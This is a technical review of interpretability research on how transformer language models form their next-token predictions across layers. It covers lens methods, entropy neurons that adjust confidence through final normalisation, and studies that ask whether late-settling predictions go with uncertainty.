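Haim and McNamee conclude that a vector's direction controls which token the model predicts, but only in the late layers. Changing only the angle of the last token's vector worked in the last third of the layers. Changing only the angle of the input tokens' vectors failed at every layer, and changing only the length failed everywhere.

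The success of the late edits is convincing but not very surprising, because giving the last token the average direction of an "October" prompt is close to pasting in such a prompt's state, and length makes no difference after the final normalisation. Length can still affect how sharp the distribution is, but a comparison between two months would largely miss this. The failure of the early edits is harder to interpret. The original input edit added a difference and kept everything else in the token's state, while the angle-only edit overwrote the whole direction, so the two differ in more than length. A cleaner test would add the original vector and then rescale the result to its old length. If that also failed in the early layers, length would have to carry part of the information there.

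### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose a more general account of what happens at each depth. In their study, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, examined 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and suggested four overlapping stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
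2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers build up information about meaning, with little progress towards a particular next token.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle, many components together turn this information into candidates for the next token.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove candidates and features that no longer help, which narrows the distribution.

Lad and colleagues first tested GPT-2 and Pythia models without a lens, by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two neighbouring layers and running the rest as usual. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, and changes to the middle layers did the least damage. Deleting the first layer made every model produce very flat distributions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

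If a single middle layer determined the predictions, deleting it should change many of them. The small effect of deleting a layer suggests that several layers contribute to the same result, or that later layers can make up for a missing one. Each prediction could still depend on one decisive layer, provided that the layer differs between tokens.

Lad and colleagues based the last two stages mainly on individual neurons. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. A "prediction neuron" makes a small set of tokens much more likely, and a "suppression neuron" makes a small set much less likely. Prediction neurons begin to appear about halfway through the models and are most common at around 85% of the depth. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the feed-forward blocks add longer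 vectors to the residual stream.

This count makes the same assumption about format as the logit lens, so it would miss a middle-layer neuron whose output later layers have to translate. The rise in prediction neurons after the midpoint may therefore be partly due to a change in format rather than the start of prediction. The assumption is much safer for the last few layers, so the evidence for suppression neurons is stronger.

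In another test of sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five neighbouring layers twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final distribution below that of the unmodified model, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark results. Late layers therefore sharpen the distribution, at least when they run twice. The result doesn't show how they do this. Adding nearly the same vector a second time could widen the gaps between logits without removing any obsolete feature.

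In GPT-2 Small, removing the last block changes the most likely token at a fair number of positions. The last block therefore does more than sharpen the distribution, and predictions at those positions have not settled before the fourth stage.

### Gradual refinement or sudden decision

Whether predictions appear to develop gradually across layers or change at a single layer depends partly on what one measures. Suppose a token starts 1.25 logits behind its only competitor and gains 0.5 on it at each layer. Its probability rises gradually, from 0.22 to 0.32, 0.44, 0.56, 0.68 and 0.78, but the top token changes only once, between the third value and the fourth. Averaging can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If ten predictions switch from wrong to right, one at each of ten successive layers, average accuracy rises steadily by ten percentage points per layer.

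Most evidence for gradual refinement consists of such averages. Lombardo and colleagues trained a corrected lens for each of their eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. The share of positions where the model's final prediction already ranked first rose continuously through the whole network. They divide the layers into three phases by how much the directions the lens relies on change from one layer to the next. In about the first 20% of layers, the model assembles candidate tokens. It narrows them down in the next 59%, and in the last 21% it converts the chosen token into the form that the unembedding matrix needs. Deeper models have a longer middle phase, while the other two phases hardly grow.

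The boundaries between these phases are weaker evidence of sudden change than they may seem, because the method always places one boundary in each half of the network. On the two 32-billion-parameter models, the logit lens recovered almost none of the final tokens before the last phase, while the corrected lens recovered some from the first layer. With the logit lens alone, these models' predictions would appear to settle suddenly at the end.

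In Hu's logit-lens results, the entropy of the decoded distribution rises with depth and then drops around the middle of the network, before the top token settles. This suggests that the model first narrows the set of likely tokens, then settles on the top one, and then, as Lioubashevski and colleagues found, settles on the next-ranked tokens. A corrected lens might move both the entropy drop and the settling of the top token to earlier layers, and it isn't known whether their order would stay the same.

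The best evidence for a sudden change comes from the calendar task, and its design helps explain the suddenness. All 144 prompts have the same form, with the interval, the month and the answer in fixed places, so the model probably moves the information to the last position at about the same layer every time, which produces a step in the average. Ordinary text mixes easy and hard positions, so the average would look smooth even if each position had its own step. Haim and McNamee describe the rearrangement of angles in ordinary text as more gradual than the switch between their two kinds of edit.

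The two views are therefore compatible. Information can reach the last position within a few layers, while the logits of the candidates drift apart over many. The experiments on deleted layers favour the gradual view for the middle of the network, and none of the experiments without a lens shows a single layer that decides most predictions. How far each of the main findings depends on a lens is as follows:

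| Finding | Does it depend on a lens? |
|---|---|
| Common tokens dominate early guesses | Yes, and the logit lens gives the opposite result |
| Function words settle before content words | Yes, measured with the tuned lens |
| 33% to 85% of tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers | Yes, and a tuned lens would probably give lower figures |
| Prediction neurons appear from the middle of the network | Partly, because the method reads weights through the unembedding matrix |
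| A patched state carries its set of options with it from later layers | No |
| Input edits work early and output edits work late | No |
| Angles track differences between final distributions only in late layers | No |
| Models tolerate the loss of a middle layer | No |
| Repeating late layers lowers final entropy | No |

The findings in the lower half are more secure, but they describe tasks, layers or averages over many prompts. None gives the layer at which a particular prediction settled, so researchers still need a lens to compare how late each prediction settles with the model's confidence in it.

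## How the last layer adjusts confidence without changing the prediction

The last layer of a language model can replace the top token, or keep it and change its probability. One way to change only the probability is through the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its length. If a neuron lengthens the hidden state in a direction that hardly affects the logits, the division shrinks all the logits together, much as a higher temperature would.

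### Turning length into temperature

Split the last hidden state into two perpendicular parts. The first, of length a, determines the logits. The second, of length b, lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The whole vector has length √(a² + b²), and RMSNorm divides by this length and multiplies by √d. (One can treat its learned factors as part of the unembedding matrix.) After normalisation, the part that determines the logits has length

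√d × a / √(a² + b²).

Every logit is proportional to this length, so increasing b shrinks them all by the same factor. Suppose that a = 3 and that three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0 when b = 0:

| b | Scale factor | Logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.3, 1.7, 0 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
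| 6 | 0.45 | 1.8, 0.9, 0 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The order of the tokens never changes. Raising b from 0 to 4 has the same effect as a temperature of 5/3, or about 1.67. A neuron can also sharpen the distribution by adding a vector that cancels some of the second part.

Rescaling the whole last hidden state leaves the output unchanged, because a and b change in proportion. For example, doubling a state with a = 3 and b = 4 gives a = 6 and b = 8, and the factor is still 0.6. Rescaling the state at an earlier layer can still change the output, because the later blocks add outputs of about the same size as before to a state that is now larger or smaller.

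With LayerNorm, the match with temperature is only approximate, because LayerNorm's learned offset adds a fixed amount to each token's logit that the division doesn't shrink. For example, if the hidden state contributes 4 and 1.5 to two logits and the offset contributes 0 and 1, the logits are 4 and 2.5. Multiplying the hidden state's contributions by 0.3 changes the logits to 1.2 and 1.45, so the second token now ranks higher. Changes in b can therefore reorder tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia, at least in near ties. Llama models use RMSNorm, which has no such offset.

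### Directions that hardly affect the logits

This mechanism requires directions in the hidden state that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing. To look for them, Stolfo and colleagues first subtracted the mean over all tokens from the matrix, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. They then used a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the hidden state and gives each a singular value. This value is how far the vector of logits moves when the normalised state moves one unit along that direction.

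GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix has 768 singular values. They drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions the effective null space. One might expect a model that has to encode 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions to use them all.

Dropout may be part of the reason. This training method randomly sets some components of the hidden state to zero, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially for the last ten or so directions. The researchers made this comparison on only one small model, and they don't rule out that entropy neurons also form without dropout.

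### How researchers find entropy neurons

Each neuron in a feed-forward block computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier work on GPT-2 found a few last-layer neurons with long output vectors that seemed to have little effect on any particular token, and named them entropy neurons. Training usually penalises large weights, so these vectors should have shrunk if they did nothing.

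To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector w with each token's row in the unembedding matrix:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of cos(w_t, w).

Entropy neurons have a long output vector but a low variance, which means they affect all tokens about equally instead of promoting some and suppressing others. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues selected six of the 3,072 neurons in the last block, and all six wrote almost entirely into the null space.

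The weights alone don't show that these neurons work through the normalisation. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over many texts (mean ablation) and measured the absolute change in the loss in two ways:

- **Total effect:** they recomputed the normalisation from the altered hidden state.
- **Direct effect:** they kept the denominator of the normalisation at its original value.

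In the example with a = 3 and b = 4, suppose one neuron supplies all of b, its average activation is zero, and the top token is the actual next token. Ablating the neuron lowers the loss from 0.33 to 0.14 nats, a total effect of 0.19. If the denominator is held fixed, ablation doesn't change the logits, so the direct effect is zero.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct and total effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. Many interpretability methods hold the normalisation fixed, so they would miss most of these neurons' effect.

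### Differences between models

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in seven models: GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia-410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They measured how much of a neuron's effect depends on the normalisation as

1 − direct effect / total effect.

This share was about 80% for the strongest neurons in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The temperature account therefore describes the first three models well, but in Pythia and Gemma these neurons also change the logits in other ways.

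The formula doesn't strictly give a share, because both effects are averages of absolute changes. If a neuron's direct effect raises the loss on a token by 0.1 and its effect through the normalisation lowers it by 0.1, the total change for that token is zero even though the neuron acts through both routes. The figures are therefore better for comparing neurons than for dividing an effect into parts.

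Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B and measured, over 4,000 tokens, how much the entropy changed and how often the top token changed. Ablating the entropy neurons clearly changed the entropy but rarely changed the top token.

### When a flatter distribution helps

Neuron 11.2378 (index 2378 in layer 11, the last of 12 layers counted from zero) was one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues lowered its activation to the average wherever it was higher and measured the change in loss on individual tokens. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one web text, GPT-2 Small confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's high activation reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had the same pattern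 of effects.

Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging, and the three-token example shows when it lowers the average loss. Going from b = 0 to b = 4 raises the loss by 0.19 nats if the first token comes next and lowers it by 0.61 if the second does. If the next token is always one of these two, the flatter distribution has the lower average loss whenever the first token is right less than about 77% of the time. Training can therefore favour a neuron that is active mainly in contexts where the rest of the network tends to be overconfident.

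The last layer may hold down a model's confidence on repeated text. When a passage appears for the second time, a model can predict most of it by copying, but the second version may diverge from the first at any point. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. Both loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Limiting neuron 11.2378 to its average activation from the first half cut the already low entropy in the second half by up to 70%.

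The same intervention cut entropy by up to 20% in natural text with repeated six-token phrases. Another neuron, 11.2870, was most active on the first few tokens of a repetition. After "Mr. Smith … Mr.", for instance, the next word may well be a different name, so high confidence in "Smith" would be premature.

Ablating entropy neuron 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised entropy in the repeated text, so these two neurons must have been sharpening the distribution rather than flattening it. Cancelling part of b, as described above, would have this effect, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test that explanation.

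### The link to induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the predicted probability that B comes next. To see whether these heads influence entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues switched off three of them in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 Small by forcing each to attend only to the first token, as attention heads often do when inactive. Switching off the strongest head cut the activation of neuron 11.2378 in the repeated half from about 9 to about 4. Switching off the other two as well brought it close to its level in the first half. Switching off comparable heads in the same layers had little effect.

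The neuron seems to respond more to repetition itself than to which token comes next. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output with its average output during repetition, which removes information about specific tokens, the activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. However, inserting that same average in the first half, where nothing was repeating, barely raised the activation, so some other component must also contribute. In five of the six neurons, the signal seems to pass through later layers rather than come directly from the induction heads.

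### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also described a second kind of neuron that works directly on the logits. When the context gives little information about the next token, a reasonable fallback is to predict each token according to its overall frequency. In Pythia-410M, the output distribution was closer to these overall frequencies when its entropy was higher. The comparison was possible because Pythia's training text is public, so its token frequencies can be counted.

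A token frequency neuron adds a multiple of the log frequencies to the logits. If it adds α log fᵢ to the logit of token i, where fᵢ is the token's frequency, the new probabilities are

new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ × fᵢ^α.

A positive α favours common tokens and a negative α favours rare ones. To identify token frequency neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron in the last layer and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the measurement after restoring the logits' original component along the log frequencies. For a token frequency neuron, this removes much of the effect. They found such neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small.

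Token frequency neurons can change the prediction. Suppose a rare token leads with probability 0.40 and a token 100 times as common has 0.38. Adding the log frequencies to the logits, scaled by α = 0.05, multiplies the common token's odds against the rare one by 1.26, which puts it ahead. These neurons therefore separate confidence from the choice of token less cleanly than entropy neurons do.

When neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M is more active, the model's output moves closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so favouring rare tokens brings the output closer to those frequencies.

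The same neuron raised entropy on ordinary text and lowered it on repeated text. This may be because suppressing common tokens narrows the lead of a common token but widens the lead of a rare one, and a model can confidently predict rare tokens in repeated text.

### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on the normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

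They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant close to its average, so that the LayerNorm divides every vector by the same number. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the models, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model on web text between steps. As a control, they fine-tuned copies that kept LayerNorm. On held-out text from other sources, the models without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best version with LayerNorm.

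In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out both with and without LayerNorm for having long output vectors and writing mainly into the null space. In the original model, ablating all three cut entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, ablating them had no measurable effect on entropy or loss.

This result follows almost directly from the derivation. With a constant denominator, the logits don't depend on b, so a vector in the null space can't affect them. The experiment confirms that the neurons have no other important route to the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much the original model relied on them.

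The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The loss of entropy neurons explains only part of this, since ablating the top three in the original model reduced entropy by little more than 3%, compared with about 12% here.

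Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small control, which lowered its average entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, about 2.79 nats. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, so the loss gap can't be only due to how sharp their distributions are.

The figures for GPT-2 XL suggest that fine-tuning itself is another cause. The last column applies the calibration gap defined earlier, in which a negative value means overconfidence:

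| GPT-2 XL | Log loss | Entropy | Entropy minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | −0.146 |
| Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | 2.540 | 2.358 | −0.182 |
| Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | −0.187 |

Nearly all of the change in the gap also appears in the control. The expected calibration error, however, stayed at 0.022 in the control and rose to 0.025 without LayerNorm. By both measures, removing LayerNorm affected calibration much less in the largest model than the comparison for GPT-2 Medium suggests. GPT-2 XL also responded differently from the smaller models when Baroni and colleagues ablated its top three entropy neurons, although the direction they report conflicts with their GPT-2 Medium result.

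The control isn't a perfect match because the control models were trained without a penalty that Baroni and colleagues used while removing LayerNorm. The penalty encouraged hidden states at different positions to have the same standard deviation before the final normalisation. Entropy neurons work by making that standard deviation vary, so the penalty directly discouraged their effect.

Normalisation also limits confidence directly, without involving neurons. It fixes the length of the vector that the unembedding matrix receives, so a token's logit cannot exceed that length times the length of the token's row in the matrix. Without LayerNorm, logits have no such limit. The modified GPT-2 XL had losses of up to 5 million nats on single tokens in three texts containing characters absent from the fine-tuning data.

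### Is the null space really inert?

In the derivation, the second part of the hidden state has no effect on the choice of token. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this assumption in ten base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu replaced the hidden state's component in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of same-sized changes in random directions. Xu kept the denominator of the normalisation fixed, which excluded the temperature effect.

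As expected, changes along the smallest directions generally moved the logits less than the random changes did. But on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, and they replaced the top token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. The effect was similar in two instruction-tuned models, tested on web text without a chat format.

This is because a singular value reflects changes to all tokens' logits equally, while a prediction depends mainly on the few likely tokens. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of about one half. Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 moves the full list of logits by a distance of only 0.7, but it shifts the probabilities to 73% and 27%. Moving each of 50,000 logits up or down by 0.01 covers a distance of 2.2, yet changes neither probability by more than about half a percentage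 point. Xu found that the difference between the two leading tokens lies disproportionately in the directions with the smallest singular values.

Xu's result doesn't refute the account of entropy neurons, because he replaced everything in those directions, whereas an entropy neuron adds a vector in one fixed direction, which may not separate the leading candidates. He also used 5% of the directions, more than the 1% to 2% that Stolfo and colleagues treated as the null space. But his result does mean that a neuron can pass the usual tests, with a low LogitVar and an output in the null space, and still change which of two likely tokens ranks higher. To show that a neuron adjusts only confidence, researchers have to check how often ablating it changes the top token.

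### Answers that conflict with the context

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether ablating entropy neurons changes a model's factual answers. Their prompts stated something false and then began the same sentence again, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy the context ("Italy"), use what it learned in training ("France") or give some other answer. The researchers recorded whether ablation moved the answer from one of these categories to another.

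When Tighidet and colleagues ablated entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, 99.5% of the answers based on training stayed in that category. Only 0.4% switched to the context, against 0.2% when they ablated random sets of neurons. The effect was clearer for answers that had matched neither source, of which 2.5% switched to the context, against 0.3% in the controls. They also report shifts towards the context of 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, which fits the results on repeated text. The evidence is weaker for Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, where ablating entropy neurons caused more switches in total than about 92% of the random sets did, compared with 99% in the other models.

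Every answer in this study came from greedy decoding, so changing the temperature alone can't change an answer. The switches must therefore come from the neurons' direct effects on the logits or, in models with LayerNorm, from the LayerNorm offset. They are rare enough that it is still fair to say these neurons hardly change the order of the tokens.

The study also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, unlike those in GPT-2, have shorter output vectors than other neurons. A search based on vector length could miss them.

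### Entropy neurons after post-training

Post-training usually makes models more confident, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference. The study compared base models with their post-trained versions. To identify entropy neurons in each model, it took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The base and post-trained versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights.

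That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison covers the neurons' output weights, but their effect also depends on how active they are, which post-training could change through any earlier layer. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the same neurons kept their characteristic output weights but had no effect, so their effect can't be inferred from those weights alone. Measuring the neurons' activations and ablating them in both versions of a model would be a better test.

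*DiCal* (2026) attributes overconfidence after post-training partly to changes in the final distribution and partly to changes in how predictions develop across the layers. It corrects the overconfidence with a single temperature, fitted without labelled answers by comparing the post-trained model with a pretrained one. A single temperature can't change which token ranks first, so any improvement in calibration comes entirely from adjusting confidence in the existing choices. Such an improvement doesn't show that the overconfidence arises in the last layer.

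None of these studies of entropy neurons covers a model with more than 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-70B, the output entropy depends on a signal of how surprising the last token was, but Asvin G. and Lindsey did not find out how the signal affects it. Neurons that act through the final normalisation are one possible explanation.

### Separate control of choice and confidence

A model's choice of token can be fixed long before its confidence in that token is. Even if a token has ranked first since layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, neurons in the last layer can still change the entropy a great deal. Limiting neuron 11.2378 alone cut the entropy in repeated text by up to 70%.

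The last layer can also change the prediction. In Balogh's measurements, its feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small, which contains the entropy neurons, sometimes moved the correct token into or out of first place. Some neurons in that block can change which token ranks first, and others change the size of its lead.

The mechanism also affects how to interpret entropy at intermediate layers. The logit lens applies the final normalisation to every hidden state it decodes, so the decoded entropy rises whenever b grows faster than a. Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy between layers as the model adding candidates, but growth in the null space would also flatten the decoded distribution, without adding any candidates. Recomputing the entropy without the null-space component would distinguish these two explanations.

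## Whether late commitment goes with low confidence

A prediction that settles late can end with high confidence, but less certain predictions may still settle later on average. The broadest test, on multiple-choice questions, found a weak tendency for them to do so. Results from other tasks are harder to interpret because several studies measure settling in ways that depend on the model's final confidence.

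### Why a link is plausible

Suppose that only two tokens compete and that the winner finishes with a logit G higher than the loser's. Suppose also that the last few layers change this gap by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, regardless of G. The chance that the loser was ahead before those layers is then Φ(−G / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

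| Final probability of the winner | Loser ahead earlier (s = 1) | Loser ahead earlier (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 42% | 48% |
| 0.73 | 16% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 28% |

Late settling is a strong sign of low confidence only when late changes are small, because nearly all predictions that settle late then have leading tokens with similar probabilities. It is a weak sign if late changes are large, since a prediction that ends at 95% then settles late more than half as often as one that ends at 55%. The strength of the link may therefore differ between models and kinds of text.

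### Right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Kim and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, its instruct version, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct) on 11 multiple-choice datasets. They read the models' predictions with the tuned lens. They compared wrong answers with right ones rather than measuring entropy, assuming that a model is more uncertain about a question it gets wrong.

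In every model, the average probability of the label that the model finally chose rose sharply at about the same layers for right and wrong answers. After the rise, the average stayed lower for wrong answers. The models were therefore less confident in their wrong answers but did not seem to reach them later. The distribution of prediction depths (the layers from which the final answer stays in the lead) also peaked at similar layers for right and wrong answers.

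The correlations between prediction depth and error are less clear-cut. They average 0.23 across five models and 17 test sets, some of which are parts of the same dataset or versions of it with and without a supporting passage. Kim and colleagues report that 80% of these 85 correlations are below 0.3 and 97% are positive. But in their table, 27 are above 0.3 and four are negative, so only 68% are below 0.3 and 95% are positive.

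A correlation of 0.23 with a yes-or-no variable such as error is larger than it may look. If half of a model's answers are wrong, this correlation means that wrong answers settle, on average, almost half a standard deviation later than right ones. If the depths are also normally distributed, a randomly chosen wrong answer would settle later than a randomly chosen right one about 63% of the time.

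Wrong answers can settle later on average than right ones even if the average trajectories for both rise at the same layers. In a hypothetical model, every answer settles at either layer 18 or layer 24. If 30% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers settle at layer 24, both averages jump at the same two layers, yet the correlation between depth and error is 0.2. Kim and colleagues conclude that models decide at certain layers largely regardless of uncertainty. Their conclusion fairly describes which layers matter, but wrong answers still settle at the later ones more often.

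Error is also a poor measure of uncertainty. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time, and it is just as uncertain when it is right as when it is wrong. Models also make confident errors. Both problems probably weaken the correlation, so the correlation with uncertainty itself could be higher than 0.23.

Lucky guesses may explain another of the study's findings. The difference in depth between wrong and right answers tended to be larger on datasets where the model's accuracy, corrected for chance, was higher. The trend was statistically significant in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, just short of significance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and absent in the two larger models. Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models may learn to process uncertain questions differently. But when a model does little better than chance, most of its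 right answers are guesses too, so right and wrong answers should settle at about the same depth whatever the model has learned.

Restricting the comparison to answer labels adds more noise, because one label always ranks highest, even in layers before the model has computed an answer. If those layers favour A, as Gupta and colleagues found in the middle of Pythia-6.9B, an answer of A will seem to settle early however uncertain the model is. The problem should be worst with only two labels, and three of the four negative correlations come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

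### The speed of convergence

Other researchers report stronger links. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-2 XL to supply the last word of 330 English idioms. They used the logit lens to compute −log p after each layer for the word the model eventually chose. This value was generally higher when the chosen word was wrong, and they conclude that how quickly hidden states converge reflects uncertainty.

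Their main figure, an AUROC of 0.92 for telling right words from wrong ones, comes from the last layer alone, so it doesn't measure how early the model commits. At that layer, −log p for the top token is the min-entropy of the output. Its mean was 0.43 nats for right words and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 65% and 15%. GPT-2 XL was therefore much more confident when it was right.

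The curves for earlier layers don't settle the question either. Suppose that −log p starts at 10 nats for two words and ends at 0.4 for one and 1.9 for the other. If both have completed half of their fall by layer 24, they are converging equally fast, but the second word's curve is already higher and stays so. A better test would compare each layer's distribution with the model's own final distribution, because that difference is always zero at the last layer. Brothers and colleagues preferred their measure partly because it penalises high-entropy outputs, but this makes their measure of convergence depend on final confidence.

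In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues measure, without decoding, the cosine similarity s(ℓ) between the hidden state after each layer and the last hidden state. They then find the layer τ where the similarity curve bends most. One score is higher when similarity is stable before τ, and another, the convergence score, is the average rise in similarity per layer after τ. On four question-answering datasets, using Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the combined scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84.

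The convergence score does not reward early settling, however. Similarity is 1 after the last layer L, so the rises after τ must add up to 1 − s(τ), and

convergence score = (1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ).

In a 32-layer model with τ = 24, a token with a similarity of 0.9 at layer 24 scores 0.0125, and one with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.0875. The method treats the second token as more certain, although its hidden state is much further from its final value. If τ were 30, the second token would score 0.35. The score is therefore higher when convergence is late and rapid, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

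On its own, the convergence score did little better than chance, averaging an AUROC of 0.55 across the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The stability score alone was often near chance too. For Qwen-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.47 separately but 0.77 together. Two weak scores can complement each other this well if their errors largely cancel, but Bu and colleagues don't show that this happens. Their method may be useful for detecting errors, but these results aren't good evidence that uncertain tokens settle late.

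### Noisy images and inconspicuous objects

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, provide more direct evidence because they changed the difficulty of the task themselves. They asked three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B) whether a certain object was present in a photograph. They blurred the photographs or added random noise at increasing strengths, and used the tuned lens to read the probability of "yes" after every layer.

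The leading answer flipped between "yes" and "no" from one layer to the next more often when the noise was stronger. In unaltered photographs, flips were also more common for objects that GPT-5 had rated as less salient, based on a list of the objects in the picture. Lower salience also went with later commitment and lower final confidence. This is the clearest case in which the same change in difficulty affected both commitment and confidence.

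Counting flips doesn't measure prediction depth, though, because an answer that flips four times in the first ten layers settles earlier than one that flips once near the end. Noise also changed the answers. The probability of "yes" often stayed high in the middle layers even for very noisy images, then fell in the last layers. If the middle layers lean towards "yes", every final "no" becomes the more probable answer only in the late layers, whether or not the model is sure. Comparing clean and noisy images that receive the same final answer would remove this effect. The salience result has a similar weakness if the models answer "no" more often when an object is hard to see.

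### Late settling in correct reasoning

In long chains of reasoning, late settling seems to go with correct answers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* tests eight variants of reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120B, on hard math and science problems. For each model and set of problems, the researchers sorted the responses into five groups by the share of tokens that settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Across the groups, this share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. The average correlation between low entropy and accuracy was 0.57, so more accurate responses tended to have both more late-settling tokens and lower entropy.

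Each of these correlations is calculated from only five points, so any one of them would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Still, the correlation was positive in 30 of 32 cases.

Tokens that end with low entropy are more likely to count as late partly because of how settling is defined. A token counts as settled once the Jensen–Shannon divergence between an intermediate layer's decoded distribution and the final distribution falls to 0.5. Suppose an intermediate layer splits the probability evenly between 16 candidate tokens. If the final distribution is the same, the divergence is zero and the token has already settled. If the final distribution puts all the probability on one of the 16, the divergence is 0.83 bits and the token has not settled.

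The share of late-settling tokens in a response also depends on its mix of words. In an example from gpt-oss-120B, function words and stock phrases settled early, while results after an operator such as "+" or "=" settled late. A response with more calculation and less filler would therefore have a larger share. Longer responses were less accurate on average, and some of them may have contained more filler. The study compares whole responses, so it doesn't show whether a token that settles late is more likely to be right.

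### Reasons for the different results

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Measure of settling | Measure of uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction depth among answer labels (tuned lens) | Wrong answers | Wrong answers settle slightly later |
| −log p of the chosen word at each layer (logit lens) | Wrong answers | Higher for wrong answers, but speed not isolated |
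| Slope of similarity to the last hidden state (no lens) | Wrong answers | Close to no relationship |
| Flips between "yes" and "no" (tuned lens) | Noise and low salience | More flips when the task is harder |
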